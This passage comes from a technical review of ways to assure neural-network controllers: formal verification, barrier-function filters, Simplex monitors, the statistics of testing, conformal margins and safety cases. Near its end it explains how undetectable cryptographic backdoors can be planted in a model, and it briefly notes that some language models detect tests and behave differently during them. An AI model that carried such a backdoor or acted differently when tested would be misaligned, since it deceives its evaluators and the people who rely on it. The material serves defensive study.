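The tools also found faults. Three of them produced a flight in which a simplified aeroplane leaves the permitted range, which shows that its controller breaks the requirement. Such a counterexample is as useful to an engineer as a proof, since it gives a specific case to fix.

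The problems in the competition are still small. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools that had also competed in 2025 solved essentially the same problems as they did then, although JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Barrier functions as proofs and filters

Some systems, such as a delivery robot that should never hit a wall, must avoid danger but have no single state to which they should return. A barrier function $B$ suits this requirement. It is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative on every unsafe state. If the system starts in that set and $B$ never drops below zero, the system stays safe.

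The usual way to guarantee this is to limit how fast $B$ may fall, with a stricter limit as it approaches zero. For a controller that acts in steps, the rule can be:

$$B(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B(x_t), \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

Let $B$ be the robot's distance from the wall and let $\gamma$ be one fifth, so that each step may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance. The robot may advance by up to 1 metre when it is 5 metres away, 0.8 metres when it is 4 metres away, and 0.64 metres when it is 3.2 metres away. Each step leaves at least four fifths of the distance, so the robot can keep approaching the wall but never reach it.

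Before the robot goes into service, engineers can prove that the network obeys this rule by computing sound bounds on its output and showing that, at every distance in the permitted range, the commanded move is at most a fifth of the distance. They can also enforce the rule with a filter while the robot is running. If the network outputs a 3-metre move when the robot is 5 metres from the wall, the filter cuts the move to 1 metre. It leaves a half-metre move unchanged. The filter needs no bounds on the network and no access to its weights, so it works even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. Researchers have also tried similar filters on text generated by language models.

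A filter must always have a safe command available. Newcomb and Ochoa define a control barrier function so that, in every safe state, at least one action keeps the next state safe. For a heavy vehicle, distance to an obstacle does not meet this requirement on its own. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall, its distance is positive but no command can prevent a crash. A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance from the actual distance, which gives $-30$ metres and correctly marks the state as unsafe.

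Finding a good barrier function for a complicated machine is hard, so researchers also train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, and then have to prove that the trained network is valid. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify this proof as the main bottleneck. Exact solvers scale poorly with the size of the network and the number of state variables, so they instead compute linear bounds on the barrier function, its slope and the motion of the plant. They divide the states into small cells and subdivide any cell where the bounds are too loose to show whether the barrier function is valid. This let them verify larger networks than exact solvers could.

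Such work was still uncommon in the literature that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed. Of their 46 studies, 27 are classed as computing ranges of outputs or encoding a network as constraints for a solver, and only one has barrier functions as its main method. That study derives its barrier function from a value function, a by-product of reinforcement learning that estimates how well things will go from each state.

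### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex arrangement goes further than a filter because it can take control away from the network. It combines a network that performs well but has no guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) places the burden of proof on the monitor and the simple controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the simple controller doesn't have to do the network's job. It may only need to stop a vehicle safely at the side of the road.

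The monitor must act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the same machine, with next state $1.2x+u$, now has a motor that can only produce commands between $-1$ and $1$. The simple controller pushes the state towards zero as hard as it needs to, within that limit. From $x=4$, the next state is $4.8-1=3.8$, so the error shrinks. From $x=5$, it is $6-1=5$, so the error stays the same. Beyond 5, the error grows whatever command the motor produces. The simple controller can therefore recover from any state less than 5 from zero.

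If the monitor receives the network's command before it takes effect, it can calculate the next state and reject any command that would take the machine to 5 or beyond. At $x=4$, it would reject a command of $+0.5$, which leads to 5.3, and let the simple controller bring the state to 3.8. A monitor that measures only the current state has to allow for the worst possible command, $+1$. It must switch to the simple controller at about 3.3, because from there a single bad command could bring the machine to 5. This caution reduces performance, since the network spends less time in control.

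In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this arrangement for a laboratory pendulum and a small rover. They treat the network as untrustworthy and do not try to verify it. The network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, the sensors, motors, monitor and simple controller are assigned to a second, and a separate layer of software isolates the two. This also protects against late outputs from the network and against an attacker who breaks into the network's virtual machine.

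For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues set the switching boundary with a Lyapunov function for the simple controller. Finding this function is much easier than finding one for the network, because they understand both the simple controller and the plant. For the rover, whose surroundings are too complicated to capture in equations, they use a "safety envelope", which can limit its speed and how close it comes to obstacles. This is practical, but the guarantee is weaker, because nobody has proved that the rover can recover from every state inside the envelope. They also warn that switching back and forth between controllers can itself make a system unstable.

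Other monitors do more of the analysis while the system is running. Some compute which states the plant could soon reach and switch if any of them is unsafe, provided the computer can finish in time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead checks a learned Lyapunov or barrier function during operation. Engineers have also used Lyapunov functions to monitor a network that kept learning in flight.

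Newcomb and Ochoa describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system with this structure. A network proposes a flight plan, a monitor evaluates it, and a decision component can choose a backup plan instead. The developers generated the decision component's code from a formal specification, together with proofs that the code is correct. Ordinary verification works well for a component like this because its rules fit in a table that people can read.

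### Objections and replies

All of these methods, including Lyapunov proofs and Simplex monitors, depend on a model of the plant, and the model may be wrong. If the true factor in the last example is 1.6 instead of 1.2, the simple controller can recover only from states within about 1.7 of zero, instead of 5. A monitor that waits until the state is 3.3 from zero would then switch to the simple controller after recovery had become impossible for any controller.

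The usual reply is to prove the result for a range of plants instead of a single one. The first proof in this section covers every growth factor from 1.2 up to, but not including, 1.5, so an engineer who is sure the factor lies in that range does not need its exact value. Tools can also account for bounded disturbances, such as the small unknown error in a vehicle's acceleration in one competition problem. Both methods help, but engineers still have to justify the range with measurements, and wider ranges make proofs harder.

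The competition shows how much a result can depend on assumptions about the plant. In one problem, a network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. When the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proves that the two aircraft stay apart if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same network, CORA finds a violation if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice. On a pendulum problem, immrax found a violation where the other three tools found a proof, because it made a different assumption about when the controller updates.

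Sometimes the model of the plant is itself a neural network. A stability problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a drone with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This suits verification tools because every part of the problem is then made of ReLUs. But the proof applies to the approximation, so using it for a real drone would also require a sound bound on the approximation's error.

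The number of state variables is another obstacle. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 cells for two variables but a trillion for twelve. However, tools do not have to divide every variable equally. To verify the drone task, CROWN-Reach split only four of the twelve variables and needed 1,024 pieces. CORA verified it faster by using a more flexible way of describing sets, and training for robustness can reduce the work further. Despite these advances, Newcomb and Ochoa found that many researchers had tried their methods only on small, specialized benchmarks, not in real-world conditions.

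Camera images are harder to handle than a large number of state variables. In every proof described so far, the controller receives a few quantities such as distance and speed. If it receives pixels, the proof also has to cover how each position of the car turns into an image, in any weather and with any other traffic in view, and nobody has equations for that.

One approach is to divide the system so that a perception network estimates the position from the image, and engineers prove that the rest of the loop tolerates a limited error in the estimate. In the running example, suppose the controller applies $-0.7$ times the estimated state and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1. The next state is then $0.5x$ plus an error of at most 0.07, and the system settles within 0.14 of zero. But somebody must still show that the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1, and with images the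 evidence for that usually has to come from samples.

Newcomb and Ochoa summarize another method, by Parameshwaran and Wang, that learns to use fewer numbers to describe the images a controller receives and carries out the proof on that description. This makes the calculation manageable, but the proof does not cover real scenes that the description cannot represent. For some hazards, a monitor with its own distance sensor may be better, since it can stop a vehicle without interpreting the image.

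A final objection is that a proof covers only the requirements someone has written down. The robot's filter keeps it away from the wall, but if nobody included a requirement to avoid people, it may run into someone standing in front of the wall. Control theory has an advantage here over methods that consider only the network, because many requirements for a plant, unlike those for an image, are easy to write as formulas. Fink and colleagues give the example of a temperature that "must never go above 60°C".

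Turning an engineer's intention into a formula still takes several people. Fink and colleagues describe a procedure, based on recent standards, in which a safety engineer identifies the hazards, a control engineer turns them into limits on the plant, and a specialist in formal methods writes those limits in a form that a tool can check. They often have to repeat the process because their fields use different terms and they misunderstand one another. The process can expose vague or contradictory requirements, but it gives no assurance that the team has thought of every hazard, and better bounds on the network would not reveal any that the team missed.

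## What can be inferred from a model's inputs and outputs alone?

A proof about a closed loop can leave open a question that only data can answer, such as how wrong a camera's estimate of a car's position might be. Testers answer such questions by running the model on inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, counting the failures, and calculating how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. They don't need to examine the model's internals. The main weakness of sampling is that ruling out a rarer failure takes a larger sample.

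### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a network that looks for pedestrians fails on an unknown fraction $p$ of images. If a tester draws $n$ images independently, the chance that the network gets all of them right is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the tester rules out every value of $p$ that would have made it very unlikely, with less than a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n < 0.05 \quad\text{when}\quad p > 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

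The 3 in the formula comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about $-3$. After 1,000 images without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the network fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of such images. With one failure the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

The result is a confidence bound, which means that a tester who follows this procedure will set the bound too low at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the model's true failure rate. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular network fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of images. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the network, which Bayesian methods include.

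The network's size doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with ten neurons needs as many test images as one with a billion weights. Delseny and colleagues discuss other bounds, which predict performance on new data from the errors on the training data. These have to hold for every setting of the weights that training could have chosen, and for deep networks they are usually too loose to be useful. A bound from fresh data avoids this problem because it only has to hold for one network, whose weights the developers fixed before the tester drew the sample.

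Developers lose this advantage if they retrain the network after a failure and test it again on the same images. The network that eventually passes has in effect been trained on the test images, so a fair result requires new ones. Ashmore and colleagues note that a verification dataset may also include examples chosen to demonstrate a particular aim. Testers have good reason to include glare, or a pedestrian in a wheelchair, but only randomly drawn images count towards $n$.

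The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. Delseny and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian is far worse than a false alarm that makes the car brake needlessly, yet the usual training scores weight the two errors equally. A tester should therefore count them separately. A low failure rate per image can also mean many failures an hour. A network that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would allow 108 failures in that time.

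### Tests that would take longer than history

Aircraft designers often work with a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turned this arithmetic into a general argument. Their example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion, a limit ten times stricter than the one above. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

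They found one exception. What matters is the number of decisions the software makes, so a tester can get through a great deal of operation quickly if the software acts rarely and each test is short. The table gives their figures for the same requirement when each test takes a tenth of a second:

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
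| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A flight controller belongs in the top row. Butler and Finelli also assumed that nobody could afford to test more than about ten copies of an expensive aircraft computer. A neural network is easier to copy, and a developer who could run one on a million processors would finish even the testing required by the top row in little more than a year. But the inputs would have to come from a simulator, and the result would hold for real flights only if the simulator produced situations in the same proportions as real flights do.

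Testers usually repair the faults they find, but reaching a very low failure probability this way can take impractically long. In an older experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six recorded stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). I expect this kind of extrapolation to be even less reliable for a learned model, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input, including those it used to handle correctly.

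The limits of testing apply to all software, whether or not engineers can read it. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Engineers who write ordinary flight software can add evidence from reviewing its design, but the limits of testing matter much more when that evidence is missing.

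### What driverless cars have shown

Cars are easier to test than aircraft in this respect, because they are usually compared with human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, puts that rate into the zero-failure formula. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

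That is the best case. If the cars killed people about as often as human drivers do, estimating their fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take roughly 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Injuries are some seventy times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates would take only a few million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are already on the roads.

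This is more or less what happened. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Waymo, the taxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Outcome of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
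|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

The first row works out at about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over that distance, so chance can't explain the difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles and also found a large reduction. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

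Waymo's total is very close to 275 million miles, but it does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which allows no deaths, whoever is to blame. Humanoid Liability, a website about robotics law, describes a 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding Tesla hit a driverless Waymo waiting at a red light, and a person died. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

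Crash rates also depend on everyone else on the road. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 driverless crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's figures show 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, and careful driving can do little to prevent a car from being hit from behind.

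No single version of the software drove all those miles, which is the most serious difficulty for verification. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's effect on road safety, but the zero-failure bound applies to one fixed system, and the next release may be worse. To decide whether a release is safe enough, Waymo relies on a separate review beforehand rather than on the crash record.

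A good average can also hide a particular fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses that were flashing their red lights. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record, an online register of such cases, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. The recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents would not have affected the injury figures.

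### Replacing trials with assumptions

Testers need fewer trials if they make assumptions. One old idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Testers can then calculate the combination's reliability from a moderate amount of testing on each version, instead of testing the combination for centuries.

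The calculation depends entirely on the assumption that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, and they failed together so much more often than expected that Knight and Leveson could reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. Programmers working separately had trouble with the same inputs. Testing also can't easily show whether failures are independent. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, even though that rate might be hundreds of times higher than independence would predict.

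Neural networks could easily have the same problem, since developers often train them on similar data. The paired runway-sign networks come from different designs and simulators, which is a good reason to expect some of their errors to differ, but this doesn't show how often both will be wrong together.

#### Prior knowledge

An engineer may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it, such as the record of an earlier version. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it requires the engineer to state how probable every possible failure rate is, and few engineers could defend that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one limited statement about these probabilities, and it makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

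Suppose the engineer is confident to degree $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most some higher rate $b$. The least favourable opinion that fits this statement puts all of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$. It puts the rest just above $b$, where an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After $n$ trials without a failure, the engineer's confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is therefore at least:

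$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Let $b$ be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let $\varepsilon$ be a tenth of that. An engineer who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car is ten times safer than a human driver needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe. One who starts out 50 per cent confident needs 300 million, which is more than the zero-failure formula asks for with no prior knowledge at all. (The two figures of 95 per cent mean different things, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

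The engineer's initial confidence may be too high. If the evidence justified only 70 per cent instead of 90, the same 76 million miles would raise that confidence to 83 per cent. The method makes conservative assumptions about the details of the engineer's opinion but takes the initial confidence as given. Design review can partly support that confidence for ordinary software, but an opaque model needs other evidence, such as a control-theoretic proof or records of how the developers built the model.

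#### Simulation steered towards failures

Testers can use a simulator to search for situations in which a self-driving car fails. A search program varies a scenario, for example by making a pedestrian step out sooner or lowering the sun, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision. This can find failures far faster than random driving, and developers can use each one to improve the car. But the number of failures found does not show how often they would happen in ordinary traffic. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have started from the wrong scenario.

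Importance sampling can estimate a rate even when the simulation is steered. If a car brakes too late only when the error in its speed sensor exceeds four standard deviations, and these errors follow a bell curve, it will brake too late about 32 times in a million. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 10 per cent would take about 3.2 million ordinary simulated runs.

The tester can instead move the bell curve so that its centre is at four standard deviations, which makes the car fail in about half the runs. To correct for this, the tester gives each failure a weight, equal to how probable the sensor error is in reality divided by how probable it is in the altered simulation:

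$$w(z) = \frac{\text{real probability density of } z}{\text{simulated probability density of } z}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures}} w(z_i)$$

An error of 4.5 standard deviations has a weight of about 0.000045. The total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs is an estimate of the real failure rate. In this example, about 450 runs give as precise an estimate as 3.2 million ordinary ones.

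Getting an accurate estimate from fewer runs depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the car also brakes too late when the sensor error is below minus three standard deviations, for a reason nobody has thought of. Together, the two causes produce about 1,380 failures in a million runs. The altered simulation would almost never generate the second kind of failure, so the tester would still report about 32 in a million, with a small margin of error, when the true rate was more than 40 times higher.

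An engineer might find the second cause in a readable program by reading the faulty condition in the code, but the tester of an opaque model has to keep some ordinary runs as a check. Three thousand such runs would have about a 98 per cent chance of revealing this fault, and a rarer fault would need more. The estimate also depends on the simulator and on the assumed bell curve. Real sensors may produce large errors much more often than a bell curve predicts, and more simulation would not correct that.

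### Putting a margin on a single answer

A failure rate describes a model's performance over many inputs, but a controller often has to decide how far to trust a single answer. Many networks attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer, but Delseny and colleagues warn that it is usually a mistake to read this score as a probability. They suggest conformal prediction, which needs no retraining, only a set of calibration cases that the developers have not used for anything else. Other researchers calculate Bayesian intervals, which requires access to the network's weights.

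An engineer might test a network that estimates the distance to the car in front on 99 cases in which the true distance is known. The size of the network's error in each case is the score for that case. If the engineer will accept a margin that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 1.8 metres, every new estimate gets a margin of 1.8 metres either way.

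The reason for choosing the 90th is that the next case will bring the total to 100. If the cases are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places from smallest to largest. It has a 90 per cent chance of being in the first 90, and then it can't exceed the threshold. For $n$ calibration cases and an error target $\alpha$, the engineer uses the score in position $k$, rounding up:

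$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The argument does not depend on how the network works or what its errors look like. The 90 per cent figure holds for a poor network as well as a good one, but the poor network has a wider margin.

A low target error rate again requires a lot of data. For a target of 1 per cent, the engineer has to use the largest of the 99 scores. For a target of one in a thousand, the engineer would have to use the 100th smallest of the 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so at least 999 cases are needed.

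The promised 90 per cent is also an average. Part of the averaging is over the luck of the calibration cases. With 99 of them, the true coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90 per cent by about three percentage points. More seriously, it averages over different kinds of input. If a tenth of the cases occur at night, the margin could be right for 95 per cent of daytime cases and only 45 per cent of night-time ones:

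$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

Someone driving at night would then have a margin that is wrong more often than right, even though the advertised figure is correct.

The engineer can fix this by calibrating day and night separately, provided there are enough cases of each. About ten of the 99 cases would be from the night, so the night-time threshold would be the largest error among them. With fewer than nine night-time cases, there would be no usable threshold. Separating rain from dry weather and motorways from city streets leaves even fewer cases in each group. The engineer eventually has to stop dividing the data, and the margin is then an average over the differences that remain within each group.

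### When past cases cannot stand for the next one

The simplest way for conformal prediction to fail is for conditions to change. If the same car moves to a northern city in winter and does half its driving at night, coverage falls from 90 per cent to 70 without any change in the network. The zero-failure bound has the same weakness, since driving without a failure in Phoenix is little evidence of how the car will perform in snow.

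If only the mix of cases has changed, the engineer can reweight the calibration cases. In this example, each night-time case would count five times as much as before, and each daytime case a little more than half as much. This works if the engineer knows the new mix and the network's night-time errors have not changed. It would not help if the car had a new camera, because the old errors would then come from a different system.

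Another remedy is to keep adjusting the margin during use. The program widens the margin each time the true distance falls outside it and narrows it slightly after each success. With a suitable rule, the long-run error rate approaches the target even if conditions change unpredictably. However, the program has to learn the true answer soon after each estimate, and errors can still cluster just after a change. A weather forecaster could accept these limits, but where errors are dangerous, as in a car that may learn of one only by colliding with something, this remedy needs to be combined with a filter or a backup controller of the kind described in the previous section.

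Dependent data cause a less visible problem. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one trial than to 1,000. A tester who puts $n=1000$ into the formula will claim a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but with $n=1$ the exact bound is 95 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

A good solution is to treat each complete drive as one case and score it by its largest error. If an engineer calibrates on 99 separate drives, the 90th smallest score is a margin that holds throughout a new drive 90 per cent of the time. A margin for the whole drive is also closer to what a closed-loop proof needs. The example at the end of the previous section required the error in the car's estimated position never to exceed 0.1, and a margin that fails on one frame in ten would break that condition about once a second.

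A 90 per cent chance of a safe drive is not enough, so the engineer would need many more drives or an independent safeguard. The drives must also use the controller that will be deployed. If engineers calibrate the position estimate while a human drives, and the network later steers closer to the kerb, the camera will record views that were rare during calibration, so the controller will have caused a distribution shift. Language models add another difficulty because some can detect a test and behave differently during it.

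### When somebody chooses the inputs

Failure rates measured by random testing are of very little use when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the adversary doesn't choose at random. If a network misclassifies one image in a billion, a driver may never encounter such an image by chance, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then use it repeatedly.

Sampling can still help if the tester controls the randomness. In a technique called randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the majority answer. A small change to the original input only slightly alters the range of noisy copies the network sees, so it can change the share of votes only by a limited amount. If at least a fraction $q$ of all possible noisy copies would give the same answer, with $q$ above one half, and the noise has standard deviation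 $s$, then no change smaller than the following distance can alter the majority:

$$r = s\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 300 noisy copies all give the same answer, the zero-failure bound shows with 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is at least 99 per cent. With $s=0.5$, the answer is then safe against any change of total size up to about 1.16, even one chosen by an attacker, and checking this requires no access to the model's weights.

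This protection requires hundreds of runs for each decision, and the noise can make the network less accurate. The guarantee covers only small changes to an input, so it would not protect against an attacker who puts up a false road sign. It also applies only to the majority answer, so the car has to use the smoothed version of the network rather than the original.

A malicious developer poses a harder problem than an attacker who only searches for mistakes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who trains a model can plant a flaw that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but anyone with a secret key can switch its answer by slightly changing the input.

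The construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. If an input contains a valid signature hidden in its fine details, the altered model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as the unaltered model would. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if the cryptography is secure.

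The flaw does not contradict the zero-failure bound. If a tester ran a billion random images without a failure, they could correctly conclude that random failures are extremely rare, but not that the model contains no deliberate flaw. For some kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a person with the weights cannot feasibly detect the flaw. Smoothing can block triggers that depend on small enough changes, without detecting them. Beyond that, a buyer has to ask who trained the model, on what data, and whether anyone else could have interfered.

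## What can records of how a model was built establish?

Process-based assurance relies on records kept while a model was being built. A buyer needs such records to find out who trained the model and on what data. If reviewers learn little from the finished weights, they can review what produced them: the requirements, the data, the training decisions, the tests and every later change. A fault in the model often starts as a fault in one of these, and people can read most of them. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, similarly argues in a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it. NASA already had process guidance for neural networks in the early 2000s.

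*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for detecting acute kidney failure that had very high reported accuracy, although 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were men. Anyone who reads a summary of the data can see, without interpreting the model's weights, that the model needs separate testing on women. The summary does not show that the model works badly for them.

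Developers usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a car will not brake for harmless objects. This claim rests on narrower ones, for instance that the test images included such objects, and each narrower claim needs a document or a result to support it. A reviewer can then challenge the argument one step at a time.

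### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use. Developers work through six stages and go back to an earlier one when a test fails.

| Stage | Evidence the developers produce | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazards, system design, surroundings, and the safety requirements given to the component | Whether the component has the right share of the safety work |
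| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements, with results of expert review or simulation | Whether meeting them would control the hazards |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and checks on the result | Whether the data suit the intended use |
| 4. Training | The model, a log of design decisions, and the developers' own test results | Whether the team had good reasons for its choices |
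| 5. Verification | Independent test results or proofs, and a log of how the team kept the work independent | Whether the model meets each requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, a log of expected errors, and plans for monitoring | Whether the system stays safe when the model is wrong |

The first two stages deal with missing requirements, a problem practitioners often report. Requirements in the first stage are written without reference to machine learning. One might be that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it. In the second stage, the team turns this into something a tester can measure, such as detecting people with 93 per cent accuracy or placing them within five pixels of their true position. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they write down. The gap matters more when a model replaces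 a driver or doctor who used to fill it with judgement.

Under the data requirements, the data must be relevant to the place of use, complete across the conditions expected there, accurately labelled, and balanced between groups. To check completeness, a team building a system to read 43 kinds of road sign might list seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. The team might then find that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. It doesn't have to fill every gap, but it must explain why the remaining ones are acceptable.

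A separate team collects the verification data with the aim of breaking the model. The developers must not see these data, or they could train the model to pass.

Opacity causes trouble in the training stage because, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to know how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing, unlike with ordinary software. They suggest that the log of earlier decisions may help. In the verification stage, each requirement needs at least one test or proof, and the result has to be meaningful in the real world. For example, a proof that a model's answer stays the same under tiny changes to every pixel does little to show whether the model works in rain.

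The last stage covers what happens in use. If the team assumed daylight, the car might measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The team also has to repeat this stage for every update, so that the safety case describes the model now in the car.

None of the six stages in AMLAS requires anyone to explain how the network reaches its answers. Developers make interpretability a safety requirement only where it affects safety, for example if a doctor must understand a diagnosis before acting on it. AMLAS also doesn't set pass thresholds, because the safety assessment of the whole system has to determine the acceptable level of risk.

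### One requirement followed through SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The code, data and safety case are public. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Its output includes no explanation.

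The team identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which the team calls "ghost braking". A driver can usually still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but cannot counteract a sudden emergency stop. To control ghost braking, the team required that false detections within 80 metres occur in no more than 0.1 per cent of images. A detection counts as false if the box the network draws overlaps too little with a real pedestrian, or if there is no pedestrian.

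A table in the safety case links this requirement to seven data requirements, which cover walking speeds, viewing angles, distances, partly hidden people and objects that are not pedestrians. The simulator offered eight suitable human figures and five plain shapes, and the team divided them so that none appeared in more than one dataset. The developers trained the network on three adults and a cylinder, then tested it on two other adults, a sphere and a cone. Engineers from a different company verified it on a woman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

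| Result on the verification data | Limit | Network alone | With run-time monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The network alone failed, with 330 false detections in 158,066 images. It passed only with a run-time monitor, a second neural network trained to compress an image into a short description and then rebuild it. The monitor rebuilds unfamiliar objects less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, and the car does not brake for it. The monitor rejected every plain shape. The remaining 23 false detections were of real pedestrians whose boxes fit badly, so braking would have been correct.

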